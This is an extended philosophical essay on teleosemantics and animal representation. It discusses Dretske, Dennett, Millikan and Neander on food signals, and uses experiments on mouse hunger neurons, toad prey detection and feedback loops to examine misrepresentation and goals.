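Dretske reached a similar view in *Explaining Behavior* while working on a different problem. He wanted to know how the meaning of a brain state could affect what an animal does. A soprano can shatter a glass by singing a word, but the word's meaning has nothing to do with the shattering. Brain states act through their electrical and chemical properties, so their meaning could seem to have no effect either.

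Dretske answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets off a particular movement, as when light from a piece of bread reaches the eye, the food cell fires, and the jaw opens. A structuring cause explains why the animal is built so that this cell, rather than some other, opens the jaw. In learning, he argued, the structuring cause can be the fact that the cell indicates food. When the animal tried biting while the cell was firing, it got food, and this reward strengthened the connection between the cell and the jaw. If the cell had fired at pebbles, biting would not have been rewarded and the connection would not have formed. For Dretske, this recruitment gives the cell its function of indicating food, so the cell misrepresents when it later fires at a pebble.

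Dretske and Dennett agree that the idle food detector has no function of indicating anything, because neither learning nor selection has put it to use. They disagree about organisms like the three strains. Dretske thinks natural selection can give an indicator a function, but he denies that this makes its meaning explain what an individual animal does. Selection eliminated animals that lacked the right connections, but it did not form the connections in this particular animal. Learning did form them in the case of the smell, so Dretske reserves the explanatory role of beliefs for states that learning has shaped. Dennett relies on both selection among organisms and learning within one brain, and he treats the built-in links as the foundation for the learned ones.

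They also differ about what content explains. Dretske wants content to be a cause, at least of the structuring kind. Dennett thinks a neurologist with complete records could predict everything the dog on the ice does without mentioning content. She could label the cells with numbers and explain every firing by thresholds and connections, but she could not explain in that way why the activity was appropriate. That explanation must refer to evolution, the dog's surroundings and the effect of its movements on them, and describing a signal as being about the steak is a short way of referring to all this. Shea (2018) takes a similar position in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, but does not treat content as only a shortcut. He argues that even when we can identify the causes of behaviour in neural terms, we understand why that neural activity produces that behaviour only by taking the activity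 to be about things in the animal's environment.

The disagreement between Dretske and Dennett affects the analysis of the food cell less than one might expect, because both would look at what makes the cell fire, what its firing leads to, and how the connection came about. They would describe their findings differently, and Dretske would say more about whether the animal had learned the connection.

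### Reports and commands

Someone who accepts that the link to action matters can still object that this link gives the food signal the wrong kind of content. Suppose the signal runs straight to the jaw muscles, so that the animal eats whenever the signal fires. Why should its content be "food here" rather than "eat"?

Whether the signal means "food here" or "eat" affects what counts as a mistake. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the shopper's list does not match what is in his basket, he should change what is in the basket, but if the detective's list does not match, the detective should change the list. A report is like the detective's list, and a command is like the shopper's. When the animal bites a pebble, a signal that means "food here"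 is false. A signal that means "eat" is neither true nor false, and the animal has carried it out by biting the pebble. It may have been a bad command, but it did not misrepresent the pebble, and a theory of content had to explain misrepresentation.

Dennett's thesis uses both sorts of content. In the example of the dog on the ice, the visual signals have the content "there's a steak" and the efferent signals have the content "get the steak". He sees little point in giving the last impulses before the muscle a content such as "contract now", because the physical account is already clear, just as it adds nothing to say that a car's starter button orders the engine to start. Dividing content in this way works well enough for a dog, which has many stages between eye and muscle, but it is not much help with strain C, where the activity that the touch produces also moves the organism.

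Millikan argued in 1995 that the simplest representations are both reports and commands. She called them "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One of her examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food, whose content is both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat it. Her proposal fits Dennett's criterion. The signal's causal link to food gives it a content that can be true or false, and its effect on behaviour gives it a content that the animal can carry out. A signal that sends the animal after a pebble is therefore false as a report, however we judge it as a command.

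But the animal in the book is supposed to recognise food, which sounds more like a report than a mixture of report and command. We have better grounds for calling a signal a report when its effects vary with the animal's other states. Suppose the food signal makes the animal eat if it is hungry, bury the food if it is full, and carry the food home if it has young. No simple command fits all of these responses, but "food here" does, because each response makes sense when food is present. If we instead read the signal as the command "eat if hungry, bury if full, carry home if there are young", the command would have to get longer every time the animal learned something new to do with food, even though the signal and its causes stayed the same. Shea devotes a chapter to the difference between descriptive and directive content, including systems where the difference is more complicated.

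We have better grounds for calling a state a command when it can produce many different movements with the same result. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs. He doubts that physiology alone would reveal anything common to these episodes that isn't also found in behaviour unrelated to food. "Get food" describes what they have in common, but a link between one signal and one response isn't enough to explain how a state could have that goal.

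Ducking when something looms up in front of us is one of the simplest links between a stimulus and an action. In *Seeing is Believing* (1996), Dennett says there is no reason to posit an intermediate state that represents the looming object in some code. This is consistent with his earlier view that a signal acquires a significance when the efferent side of the brain takes it in a certain way. He still describes ducking as a way of "taking" the stimulus, and he never thought that taking required an inscription. In his thesis he denies that stored information is a "granule or inscription" in the brain, and says that earlier encounters produce only a capacity to control appropriate behaviour. So he can still say that the looming signal is about something approaching, provided we don't imagine a message that the animal has to consult before it ducks.

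### An animal with no history

Another objection to Dennett's criterion is that if a response is appropriate because natural selection or learning preserved it, an animal with no history of either could not represent anything, however successfully it behaved.

The best-known case of this kind is in the philosopher Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, the Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and appears to go home and write philosophy. Davidson thought that it could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, or mean what he meant by "house", because it had never learned the word. He concluded that it had no thoughts.

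Suppose the lightning copies the food-detecting animal. The copy has the same food signal, which fires in response to the same things and makes it eat. Bread nourishes it and pebbles hurt its teeth. A physiologist who had not seen the lightning would find nothing unusual in her recordings of the copy, and would predict the copy's behaviour as well as she had predicted the original's. It seems strange to say that only the original's signal is about food.

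Dennett's thesis contains a less fanciful version of this case. The first members of strain A had a useful response that natural selection had not produced, and he declined to say that they were withdrawing from a painful stimulus. By the same reasoning, the copy's signal would have no content. In *Content and Consciousness* he also says that interpreting a system in terms of content relies on hypotheses about how its lucky arrangement evolved, and any such hypothesis about the copy would be false. Millikan accepts this consequence of her own theory. Dennett later wrote impatiently about Swampman, because he did not think we should test a theory on coincidences so unlikely that nobody will ever meet one. That objection is reasonable for a copy made by lightning, but it does not settle the case of strain A, because whenever a useful response begins with a mutation, some organism is the first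 to have it.

A less drastic reply is to allow more recent kinds of history. Shea considers three processes that can stabilise a system's behaviour and give it functions: natural selection, learning with feedback, and the behaviour's contribution to keeping the organism alive. On this kind of account, the copy's signal could lack content when the copy first appears but acquire it quite soon. After a few days, the copy is alive partly because its signal has led it to eat bread, and it may have learned to leave pebbles alone. Similarly, the signal in the first organism with a lucky mutation would acquire content long before the organism had any descendants. This makes the consequence easier to accept, although no representation of food would have guided the copy's first meal.

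The alternative is to drop history and count a response as appropriate if it serves the animal's needs now. The copy would then represent food from the start, and the argument against the idle food detector would still hold, since a signal that does nothing never serves a need. But the signal's content would be hard to keep stable. Suppose that members of strain C, whose ancestors lived where q was 0.7, drift into water where q is 0.4. On a historical account, the touch signal is still about food and is now usually false, which explains why the organisms keep engulfing things that harm them. If only present benefit counts, engulfing stopped being appropriate when they entered the new water, so the signal stopped being about food at that moment, even though nothing in the organisms had changed. We could then no longer say that the signal misrepresents things as food, although this is the kind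 of case where we would most want to say so.

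## Having a goal and registering that it has been reached

An action is appropriate only relative to some goal. Biting a loaf is appropriate if the animal's goal is to eat. If its goal is to escape a hawk's notice, it should lie still instead, even though the loaf is still food. So Dennett's criterion, which requires behaviour appropriate to food, also needs an account of what the animal's goals are.

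Since survival is too broad a standard to use on its own, Dennett suggests dividing it into intermediate states of affairs that usually help an animal survive, such as having eaten or having got away. He also suggests that suicide may be the most directly inappropriate activity, with masochism next, and asks what end they are inappropriate for. Suicide defeats survival, but it may achieve the person's own goal.

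What is it, then, for an animal to have a goal? Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, takes the basis of his answer from Taylor. Suppose an animal is so situated and so built that if it soon does A, it will shortly afterwards be G. Bennett writes this as A/G. An animal next to a slow rabbit may be killing/eating, and one under a fruit tree may be climbing/eating. The animal has G as its goal if a reliable generalisation is true of it:

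For any A, whenever the animal is A/G, it does A if it is physically able to.

An animal can have the goal of eating without doing everything that would get it food. If there is bread under an upturned bucket, an animal could eat it by knocking the bucket over, but if it can't smell the bread it will walk past, even if it wants to eat. In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), Bennett therefore made the animal's action depend on what it "registers" about its situation. An animal with a goal needs signals that distinguish situations where an action would achieve the goal from those where it would not.

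Having a goal also seems to require a signal that changes when the goal has been achieved. Imagine three animals that leave their nests when they are hungry. The first searches until it has eaten. The second walks for exactly ten minutes and goes home, even if it eats in the first minute. The third stops as soon as it picks up anything round. The second animal's walk may have evolved because it often leads to food, so in one sense the walk is for getting food. But the brain state behind the walk controls only walking, because finding food makes no difference to that state. The third animal could be looking for round things, or it could be looking for food and using a bad test. We have some reason to call picking up a pebble a mistake if the animal stays hungry and soon goes out again, but much less if it settles down contentedly with the pebble until it starves.

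### Recognition without an observer

Talk of an animal "recognising" that it has food could easily reintroduce the idea of an inner reader. Taylor thought that an action is directed at a goal only under a description it has for the agent, and that calling an animal's movement an action therefore implies that the animal is conscious of things as being of one kind or another. Dennett agrees with Taylor that a goal-directed event happens because some end requires it, but denies that the agent must know this. He thinks only the person explaining the movement has to know what it is for.

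He borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Someone who asks how a computer works out the digits of π could be asking about the states it passes through, the rules it follows, or the rationale of the whole procedure. We can't make sense of the computer's activity without the rationale, but the rationale is not another part of the machine, and the machine does not need to be aware of it.

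Recognising food can then be a change in what controls the animal's behaviour. When the animal gets bread into its mouth, signals from its tongue stop the search and start the swallowing. If the bread turns out to be nourishing, the movements that led to it become more likely the next time the animal is hungry. Dennett suggests that because eating too much is harmful, signals that oppose eating eventually outweigh those that favour it and inhibit the animal's efforts to eat. This is a simpler kind of recognition than recognising a friend at a station, but it still allows for error, because a pebble can set off the first changes without the later ones.

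If we combine the link between information and needs in *Content and Consciousness* with what Dennett writes about goals and feedback, we can reconstruct a criterion for when an animal's internal state guides a search for food:

1. the animal has a need that food meets;
2. while the need lasts, the state helps to produce whatever behaviour is likely to bring food in the circumstances; and
3. getting food changes signals in the animal so as to end the search, and failing to get food does not normally do so.

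The third condition is more plausible as a requirement on an animal's basic goals than on every goal that anyone can form, because people have some goals whose achievement they will never register. Someone may save money all her life so that her grandchildren will be rich after her death, and it would be absurd to deny that she has this goal because she won't be there to see it achieved. But she can register that the savings are growing, and she has learned to make plans by pursuing many goals that she did see achieved. A system that never registered any success would be a much stranger case.

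### Feedback and the Test-Operate-Test-Exit unit

In a negative feedback loop, a signal triggers a response that removes or reduces the signal's cause. When someone reaches for a book, signals from the eyes, joints and muscles indicate how far the hand still has to go, and the brain uses them to adjust the muscles until the hand arrives.

Dennett quotes descriptions of two patients by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. One has healthy muscles but gets no signals from his legs about where they are. He watches his feet as he walks and falls over if blindfolded. An arm that has "gone to sleep" is a milder version of this. The other patient has an injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When he reaches for a cigarette, his hand swings past it, then too far back the other way, and so on until it is only oscillating.

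A little arithmetic shows how the second patient could get every signal he needs and still fail. Suppose his hand is a distance e from the cigarette, and each correction moves it towards the cigarette by k times that distance. The error after the correction is

e′ = (1 − k)e.

Suppose a hand is 20 centimetres from its target. If each correction is half the remaining error, the error shrinks to 10 centimetres, then 5, then 2.5. If each correction is 2.1 times the error, the hand overshoots by 22 centimetres, then by 24.2 in the other direction, then by 26.6. So the hand needs corrections of a suitable size as well as accurate feedback about the error.

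Some movements, such as those of a pianist's fingers playing a trill, are too fast for a signal to travel to the brain and back between them. The psychologists George Miller and Eugene Galanter and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram proposed a way round this problem in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They described behaviour as made up of many short loops, each of which they called a Test-Operate-Test-Exit unit, or TOTE.

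1. Test: the unit compares an incoming signal with a standard.
2. Operate: if they differ, the unit does something that should reduce the difference.
3. Test again, and go on operating for as long as a difference remains.
4. Exit: when the signal and the standard match, the unit stops and control passes elsewhere.

In the simplest version, the unit sends one signal to contract a muscle and another to stretch-sensitive receptors in the same muscle. It compares the frequency of the signal returning from the receptors with the frequency of the signal it sent, and keeps firing until the two agree. One unit can also contain others. In hammering, the higher unit tests whether the head of the nail is flush with the wood. If it isn't, lower units take over. One raises the hammer until it is up, and another brings it down until the stroke is complete. Then the higher unit tests the nail again.

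A TOTE appears to meet the third condition, since it stops when it has reached its goal and not before. We could easily design one for the food-detecting animal. It would test whether there is food in the mouth, and if there isn't, it would move the animal towards the strongest smell of food and test again.

Dennett objects that we could just as easily design a TOTE unit that tests for a pebble. It would search, compare and stop just as efficiently while the animal starved. The equation for the reaching hand is equally neutral, because it describes how the error shrinks whatever the hand is reaching for. Miller, Galanter and Pribram knew that their feedback had no value for the organism. They contrasted it with reinforcing feedback, which strengthens something and often matters to the organism, and they considered their own notion more general. Dennett replies that it cannot be the brain's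 most basic kind of feedback. A TOTE is "mercenary" and can serve any function, so something else must explain why it serves a useful one. In a machine the explanation is the designer, but he thinks that in a brain it must be the pain and pleasure signals that were there first.

He is right that a match between a signal and a standard does not make the standard worth meeting, but he seems to go too far in concluding that reinforcing feedback is essential. Natural selection could build a TOTE with a useful standard directly, as it built the first links between touch and withdrawal, and such a unit might work throughout an animal's life without reinforcing anything. An animal needs reinforcement to acquire new standards, for example to learn that a certain smell is worth following. Every such unit requires a history or a present need that makes one standard better for the animal than another.

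### Lashley's rats

An animal that has learned to pursue a goal, and not just to make a series of movements, should be able to reach the goal by other movements when it can't make the usual ones. Dennett supports this with a remark that animals that have learned to run a maze for a reward will roll through it if their legs are amputated. He cites the American psychologist Karl Lashley for the experiment, but takes the wording, which he calls brusque, from a 1955 article by Anatol Rapoport.

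In Lashley's own account, in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), the rats kept their legs, and the amputation seems to have been added when the story was retold. The experimenters damaged the cerebellum or cut pathways in the spinal cord after the rats had learned the maze, so the rats could not use their legs normally. One rat dragged itself through with its forepaws. Another kept falling and got through by lunging. A third did roll right over at every turn, but it still avoided the blind alleys.

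The real experiment supports Dennett's point at least as well as the gruesome one. If the rats had learned only a chain of muscle contractions, they would have had to learn the maze again with new movements, but they did not. Dennett concludes that the appropriate thing is usually a certain change in the animal's relation to its surroundings, which many different movements can bring about. Similarly, Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that when a single mechanism explains everything a system does, we can describe the mechanism and leave the goal out. That is much harder when rats drag themselves, lunge and roll, because these movements are alike in where they take the rat.

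But the experiment does not show that the rats' goal was food. They might have learned a route and followed it by whatever means they had, without any signal about what was at the end. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this kind of explanation in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered nothing, so they could not learn from new pellets that pressing had become pointless. The rats with an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others, so what they had learned about the food was helping to control the pressing. Adams later found that this effect could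 disappear after much longer training, when pressing had apparently become a habit. An observer who watched only the training would therefore not know whether a rat was pressing to get the food or out of habit.

### Hunger cells in mice

Physiologists can now watch some of the cells that help start and stop an animal's pursuit of food. These include AgRP (agouti-related peptide) neurons, which lie in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and become more active when a mouse is short of energy. Yexica Aponte and colleagues showed in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) that activating only about 800 of these cells with light made mice eat voraciously within minutes.

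It would be natural to expect the cells to stay active while a hungry mouse eats and to quieten gradually as its stomach fills. Yiming Chen and colleagues found something else in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (2015). They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre while the mice moved about. When hungry mice detected food, the activity fell within seconds, before they had eaten any. Better-tasting food produced a larger fall, and the size of the fall also depended on how hungry the mouse was. (The fibre collects light from many cells together, so it does not show what each one is doing.)

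This early fall does not last unless nutrients follow. In *Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity* (2017), Zhenwei Su and colleagues found that detecting or eating food without calories reduced the cells' activity only briefly, whereas calories in the gut kept it low. For *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger* (2017), Lisa Beutler and colleagues infused nutrients directly into the stomachs of awake mice. The activity fell in proportion to the number of calories, and it made little difference whether these came from fat, sugar or protein.

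When a mouse's hunger cells go quiet at the sight of food, the mouse starts to eat, so this first fall in activity cannot simply register that the goal has been reached. A TOTE stops operating when the signal passes its test, so the system does not fit a TOTE with two tests, a quick one for signs of food and a slow one for nutrients. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), Chen and colleagues stimulated the cells for a while before giving the mice any food, then stopped. The mice ate eagerly for tens of minutes without further stimulation. The activity seems to leave behind a change that makes food more rewarding. The first fall fits better with a change from looking for food to eating it, and the lasting fall caused by nutrients is the better candidate for registering success.

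In *Negative feedback control of hypothalamic feeding circuits by the taste of food* (2024), Tara Aitken and colleagues reported an intermediate step, in which activity also dips during each bout of eating in response to a signal linked to taste. To test whether the dips mattered, they stimulated the cells exactly when the mice were eating, to cancel the dips. The mice ate more because they took longer to become full. This is stronger evidence than a recording alone, which can show that activity falls when the mouse gets food, as the third condition requires, but not that the fall helps to end the meal.

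The cells are also relevant to Dennett's claim that feedback in the brain must have a positive or negative value. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Nicholas Betley and colleagues showed that well-fed mice learned to avoid flavours and places that the experimenters had paired with AgRP activity. Hungry mice came to prefer those paired with silencing the cells. This suggests that the activity is unpleasant and that mice learn to do whatever stops it. But Chen and colleagues found in 2016 that activating the cells could be positively reinforcing. The two findings may be compatible, since hunger is unpleasant when there is nothing to eat but makes eating more pleasant when there is food. In both studies, the activity affects what mice learn to seek, which merely comparing a signal with a standard would not do.

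### Truth as what makes an action succeed

If animals have goals and can register when they have reached them, we might explain what a belief is about by asking under what conditions acting on it achieves a goal. Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1927, using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so we might say that the chicken believes they are poisonous.

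Jamie Whyte developed the idea in *Success Semantics* (1990). *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* states his principle that a belief's truth condition is the possible state of affairs that would be sufficient for the fulfilment of any desire by the action that the belief and the desire would combine to cause. Suppose Anna believes there is bread in the cupboard. If she is hungry, the belief leads her to open the cupboard, and she will get what she wants if there is bread there. Cake would also satisfy her hunger, which is why Whyte's principle refers to any desire. If she wanted to make toast, the same belief would lead her to open the same cupboard, but then bread would give her what she wanted and cake would not.

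The philosopher Robert Brandom replied in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994) that a true belief does not guarantee success. Anna may be right that there is bread in the cupboard and still fail to get it because the door is stuck. She may have no belief about the door, so we can't always blame her failure on a false belief. Whyte handles such cases by counting her as believing that there are no impediments. But if that belief is true only when nothing would make her fail, it guarantees success by definition, and the theory has not explained how she came to have a belief with such sweeping content. It is even less plausible that a mouse has such a belief.

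Dennett's criterion requires only behaviour that would be appropriate if nothing interfered. But this raises a similar difficulty about what counts as interference. If anything that makes the action fail counts, so does the absence of food, and the signal could be about almost anything. The requirement that food be the signal's normal source helps here. The mouse's search depends on solid ground as well as food, but the signal comes on with food and not with solid ground. With a theory based only on success, it would be harder to explain why the signal is about food rather than solid ground.

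The other main objection to success semantics is that it is circular. It explains what a belief is about in terms of when desires are fulfilled, but a desire is fulfilled only when the world is as the desire requires. So the desire must already have content, and the theory explains one kind of content by assuming another.

Whyte tries to break the circle by starting with desires whose fulfilment we can identify without mentioning content. On his account, what fulfils such a desire both makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. The second condition is needed because a desire can go away without being fulfilled. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. But sour milk does not encourage anyone to drink it again the next time they are hungry. Whyte then uses the desires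 he has identified to work out the truth conditions of some beliefs, and uses those beliefs to work out what would fulfil the remaining desires.

The second step is the weak one. Whyte's principle refers to any desire the belief could combine with, but at this stage he knows the fulfilment conditions of only a few. If he could use only hunger, he could not show that Anna's belief was about bread and not cake. He would need her desire for toast, which is the kind of desire he had left for the third step. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) considers the theory's problems still unsolved. Bence Nanay (2013) thinks the objections to its existing form are decisive, and tries to save the idea by applying it only to the simple mental states that immediately precede an action.

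That more modest aim suits the food-detecting animal better than it suits Anna. David Papineau proposes in *Teleosemantics* that representations are states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways appropriate to certain conditions, and that those conditions make the representations true. He applies this first to states that present something as being so, such as perceptions and beliefs, and leaves hopes and conjectures for later. The animal will starve without food whatever it thinks, so its need for food does not depend on any prior thought about food. We can also describe what quietens its hunger cells, and what it learns to repeat, without assuming that any of its states has content. The account therefore does not seem viciously circular in simple cases like this. But the condition we reach this way may not be quite the one we expected. Beutler and colleagues quietened a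 mouse's hunger cells by putting nutrients directly into its stomach, although it had neither found food nor eaten any.

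## Which content: food, meat, or a small dark moving thing

When a mouse finds a berry, it sees and smells the berry, gets it into its mouth, and soon has nutrients in its stomach. A signal that accompanies one of these events usually accompanies the others. We have been calling such signals "food" signals, but we could perhaps say they are about nutrients, or about things that look like berries. As with the pebble, the choice affects what counts as a mistake.

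### The dog and the steak

Dennett faced this choice when he described a dog that refuses to cross thin ice to reach a steak. His imaginary experimenter has nearly complete records of the dog's past brain activity, and she assigns a content to each part of its present activity.

| What the experimenter records | The content she assigns |
|---|---|
| Visual signals like those that earlier steaks produced, which now start the dog salivating | There's a steak |
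| Efferent activity that normally comes before the dog approaches or attacks something | Get the steak |
| Signals that block this efferent activity | Stop, it isn't worth the discomfort |
| The structures that developed when the dog once fell through thin ice | If ice looks like this, it is too thin to walk on |

Her records are evidence against many other explanations of why the dog stays put. The dog has noticed the steak, because the visual signals are making it salivate. It is not in a trance, because the activity that precedes an approach has begun. The signals that block its approach come from structures that developed when it fell through ice, which is evidence against a general aversion to smooth, flat surfaces. Dennett thinks her account explains the dog's behaviour better than these others, although he calls the particular contents imprecise and overly fanciful, and admits that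 the data do not strictly determine them.

The word "steak" is one source of imprecision. "Food" is too general, since the dog is more interested in steak than in dog biscuits. "Meat" implies too much, because it suggests that the dog recognises a piece of a butchered animal, and Dennett can't see how any canine behaviour could show that. "Beefsteak" would also imply that the dog knows what kind of animal the piece came from. "Steak" has much the same fault, and Dennett uses it only as an approximation.

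Instead of using English, a neurologist could invent a language, Doggish, whose words matched the distinctions the dog makes. If the dog responded the same way to steak, lamb chops and warm liver, but less eagerly to sausages, she could call everything in the first group "grof". Dennett thinks this would be tedious and gain her nothing. She would still have to explain "grof" in English, and if she could do that exactly, she would not need the new word. She also couldn't claim that the dog thinks in Doggish, only that she describes its brain in Doggish. If a colleague doubted that liver was grof, they would have to check what the dog's signals do, which they could do just as well if she had written "steak".

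He therefore recommends using ordinary English words that imply as little as possible, and warns against drawing further conclusions from their dictionary definitions. We already make this allowance for one another. Most people who talk about steak couldn't define it strictly or cut one from a side of beef.

This is sensible advice about choosing words, but better words would not settle when the dog has made a mistake. Suppose the dog pounces on a rubber steak that looks and smells just like a real one. If "grof" covers whatever the dog can't tell from steak, the rubber steak is grof and the dog has made no mistake, but if "grof" covers only things that would feed the dog, it has made one. We can't decide between these by listing the dog's discriminations more carefully, because the dog treats real and rubber steaks alike, at least until it starts to chew. Philosophers have mostly argued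 about this problem using frogs and toads.

### How a toad picks out its prey

The usual example is the frog. Its eye responds to small dark moving things, and it will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. Toads are a more useful example here because experimenters have followed the signal from the eye to the snap. In the early 1960s, the German neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert began to study how common toads recognise prey.

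Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, analysed tests in which toads watched black shapes move across a white background, 7 centimetres from their eyes. The experimenters started with a 2.5-millimetre square and lengthened it in one direction, in steps, up to 25 millimetres. They called a strip that moved lengthwise a "worm" and one that moved broadside an "antiworm", and counted how often each of 20 toads turned towards it. The toads preferred worms, and the longer an antiworm was, the less often they turned towards it. So a toad might hunt the longest strip or ignore it, depending only on whether it moved lengthwise or broadside.

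To measure this preference, the experimenters used the formula

D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W and A are the average responses to a worm and an antiworm of the same size. A toad that turned 30 times a minute towards the worm and twice towards the antiworm would score 28/32, or about 0.9. One that turned equally often towards both would score zero.

They then compared the toads' behaviour with the firing of 89 nerve cells in paralysed toads. When the strips were worms, every class of cell had a correlation of about 0.9 with the behaviour, so the antiworms were the better test. For antiworms, the correlations were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three classes of cell in the retina, and 0.2 for a class in the pretectal thalamus, which receives signals from the eye. In the optic tectum, the toad's main visual centre, one class had a correlation of 0.5 and the other 0.9. The cells with the best match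 are now called T5.2 cells. They prefer worms but also respond to other shapes, and Ewert and colleagues found no cell anywhere that responded to just one shape.

Ewert later recorded from T5.2 cells in toads that could move freely. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes a cell whose firing rose steeply when a worm came into view at the side, just before the toad turned towards it. Another cell, which responded to things straight ahead, fired briskly before the toad snapped and fell silent during the snap. An antiworm produced only an impulse or two, and the toad froze. Some of these cells send fibres to the regions that control the jaw and tongue. Electrically stimulating the part of the tectum that contains these cells makes a toad hunt when nothing is in front of it.

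The T5.2 cells are selective because signals within the tectum excite them and signals from the pretectal thalamus inhibit them. Cells in the pretectal thalamus respond strongly to large things and to things that extend across their direction of movement. After Ewert destroyed the pretectal thalamus on one side, the T5.2 cell he had been recording from fired in very strong bursts at both worms and antiworms. Toads with this damage hunt anything that moves and no longer try to escape. According to *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*, they respond more to large objects that would normally make them back away.

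Ewert calls T5.2 cells "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors" because toads also eat beetles, woodlice and millipedes. A cell's firing roughly measures the probability that a stimulus belongs to the toad's category of prey. But he defines that category by what toads will hunt, and they will hunt strips of black card. So we can't tell from his name for the cells whether a T5.2 cell is mistaken when it fires at a strip of card.

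### What the snapping mechanism needs

Millikan's answer depends on a distinction between the mechanism that produces a signal and the mechanism that uses it, which she calls the producer and the consumer. The distinction is easy to see in vervet monkeys' alarm calls, because the producer and the consumer are different animals. When one monkey gives the leopard alarm, the others run into the trees. When they hear the eagle alarm they look up, and when they hear the snake alarm they look down. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau argues that these responses determine what the calls mean. The leopard alarm is true in the circumstances where running into a tree would help the monkeys survive, whatever the caller saw.

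In the toad, the eye and the visual parts of the brain are the producer, and the mechanism that makes the toad turn and snap is the consumer. On Millikan's theory, the signal's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why that mechanism survived. Snapping helped the toad's ancestors survive when it put food into their stomachs, so the T5.2 signal means, roughly, "food there", and it is false when the toad snaps at a piece of card.

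This lets Millikan explain error straightforwardly. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* points out that something with a function can fail to fulfil it. The signal also does not have to be right most of the time, because a wasted snap does a toad little harm.

Her theory also lets content stay the same when an animal finds a new way of detecting food. Toads fed by hand become less selective and can start to hunt things they would usually ignore or avoid. If experimenters then disable part of the forebrain, the learned response disappears and the old preference for worms returns. Millikan can say that the signal to hunt meant "food there" throughout, and that the toad had learned that a hand was good evidence of food.

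Comparisons between species seem to support her view too. According to *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish*, the pretectal region appears to encourage hunting in young zebrafish but inhibits it in toads. The fish also look for small moving spots rather than long shapes that move lengthwise. "Food there" describes what the two animals' hunting signals have in common, but a description of shapes does not.

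A toad needs more than food to benefit from snapping, which makes it hard to say what its signal represents. The food must not be poisonous, the toad's tongue must reach it, and no snake should be waiting behind it. Millikan can leave out conditions that the signal does not help the toad track. For example, the signal varies with the position of the prey but not with the position of snakes. But the same reasoning makes it harder to include nourishment, because the toad's eye can't tell a nourishing worm from a strip of card. Dennett rejected "meat" because nothing the dog did could show that it distinguished meat from other things. By that standard, "food" may also be too specific for the toad's signal.

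### What the visual system responds to

Karen Neander, a philosopher who used Ewert's toads as her main example in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looked at the producer. In her view, the content of a simple perceptual signal is whatever the producing system has the function of responding to. Evolution gave the toad's visual system the function of producing T5.2 firing in response to small, elongated things that move lengthwise. The signal therefore means that there is something of that kind in a certain place. ("Small, dark, moving thing" is a familiar shorthand from the frog. It isn't quite right for the toad, which can also hunt white strips on a black background, though it is worse at telling worms from antiworms there.)

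Neander relied on how neuroscientists explain a toad's ability to tell a worm from an antiworm. They describe how cells in the retina, thalamus and tectum respond to length and width, without mentioning the prey's nutritional value. A physiologist will find nothing wrong with the visual system of a healthy toad that snaps at card in a laboratory, but a great deal wrong with that of a toad with pretectal damage that snaps at an antiworm. Neander's theory matches this difference because it implies that only the damaged toad's signal is in error. Millikan has to say that both signals are false, although she can attribute one error to unusual surroundings and the other to brain damage.

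The visual system's function can be to respond to long moving things even though those responses survived only because they led to food. Neander discussed this sort of question in an earlier article, *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995). Suppose a mutation changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then graze at higher altitudes, eat better and leave more offspring. The haemoglobin's particular contribution is to take up oxygen, and it helps with the rest by doing that. Similarly, the visual system helps to feed the toad by responding to certain moving shapes, so a shortage of food does not mean that the visual system has stopped working.

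The visual system responds to moving shapes by responding to light on the retina, so this argument might seem to imply that the signal is about the light. Neander replied that the system has the function of responding to the thing outside by responding to the light, and not the other way round, so the signal is about the thing outside. Her answer is reasonable, and better than one based on mutual information.

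The drawback is that a healthy toad could starve in a box of moving card strips while nearly all its hunting signals were correct. Neander accepted this. She was explaining perception, and a perceptual signal can represent a shape correctly without helping the toad to eat. But if the toad has no other signal that is about food, it never represents food, even while catching and swallowing worms. We would need to look for such a signal elsewhere, perhaps in whatever makes the toad swallow a worm or stop hunting once it is full.

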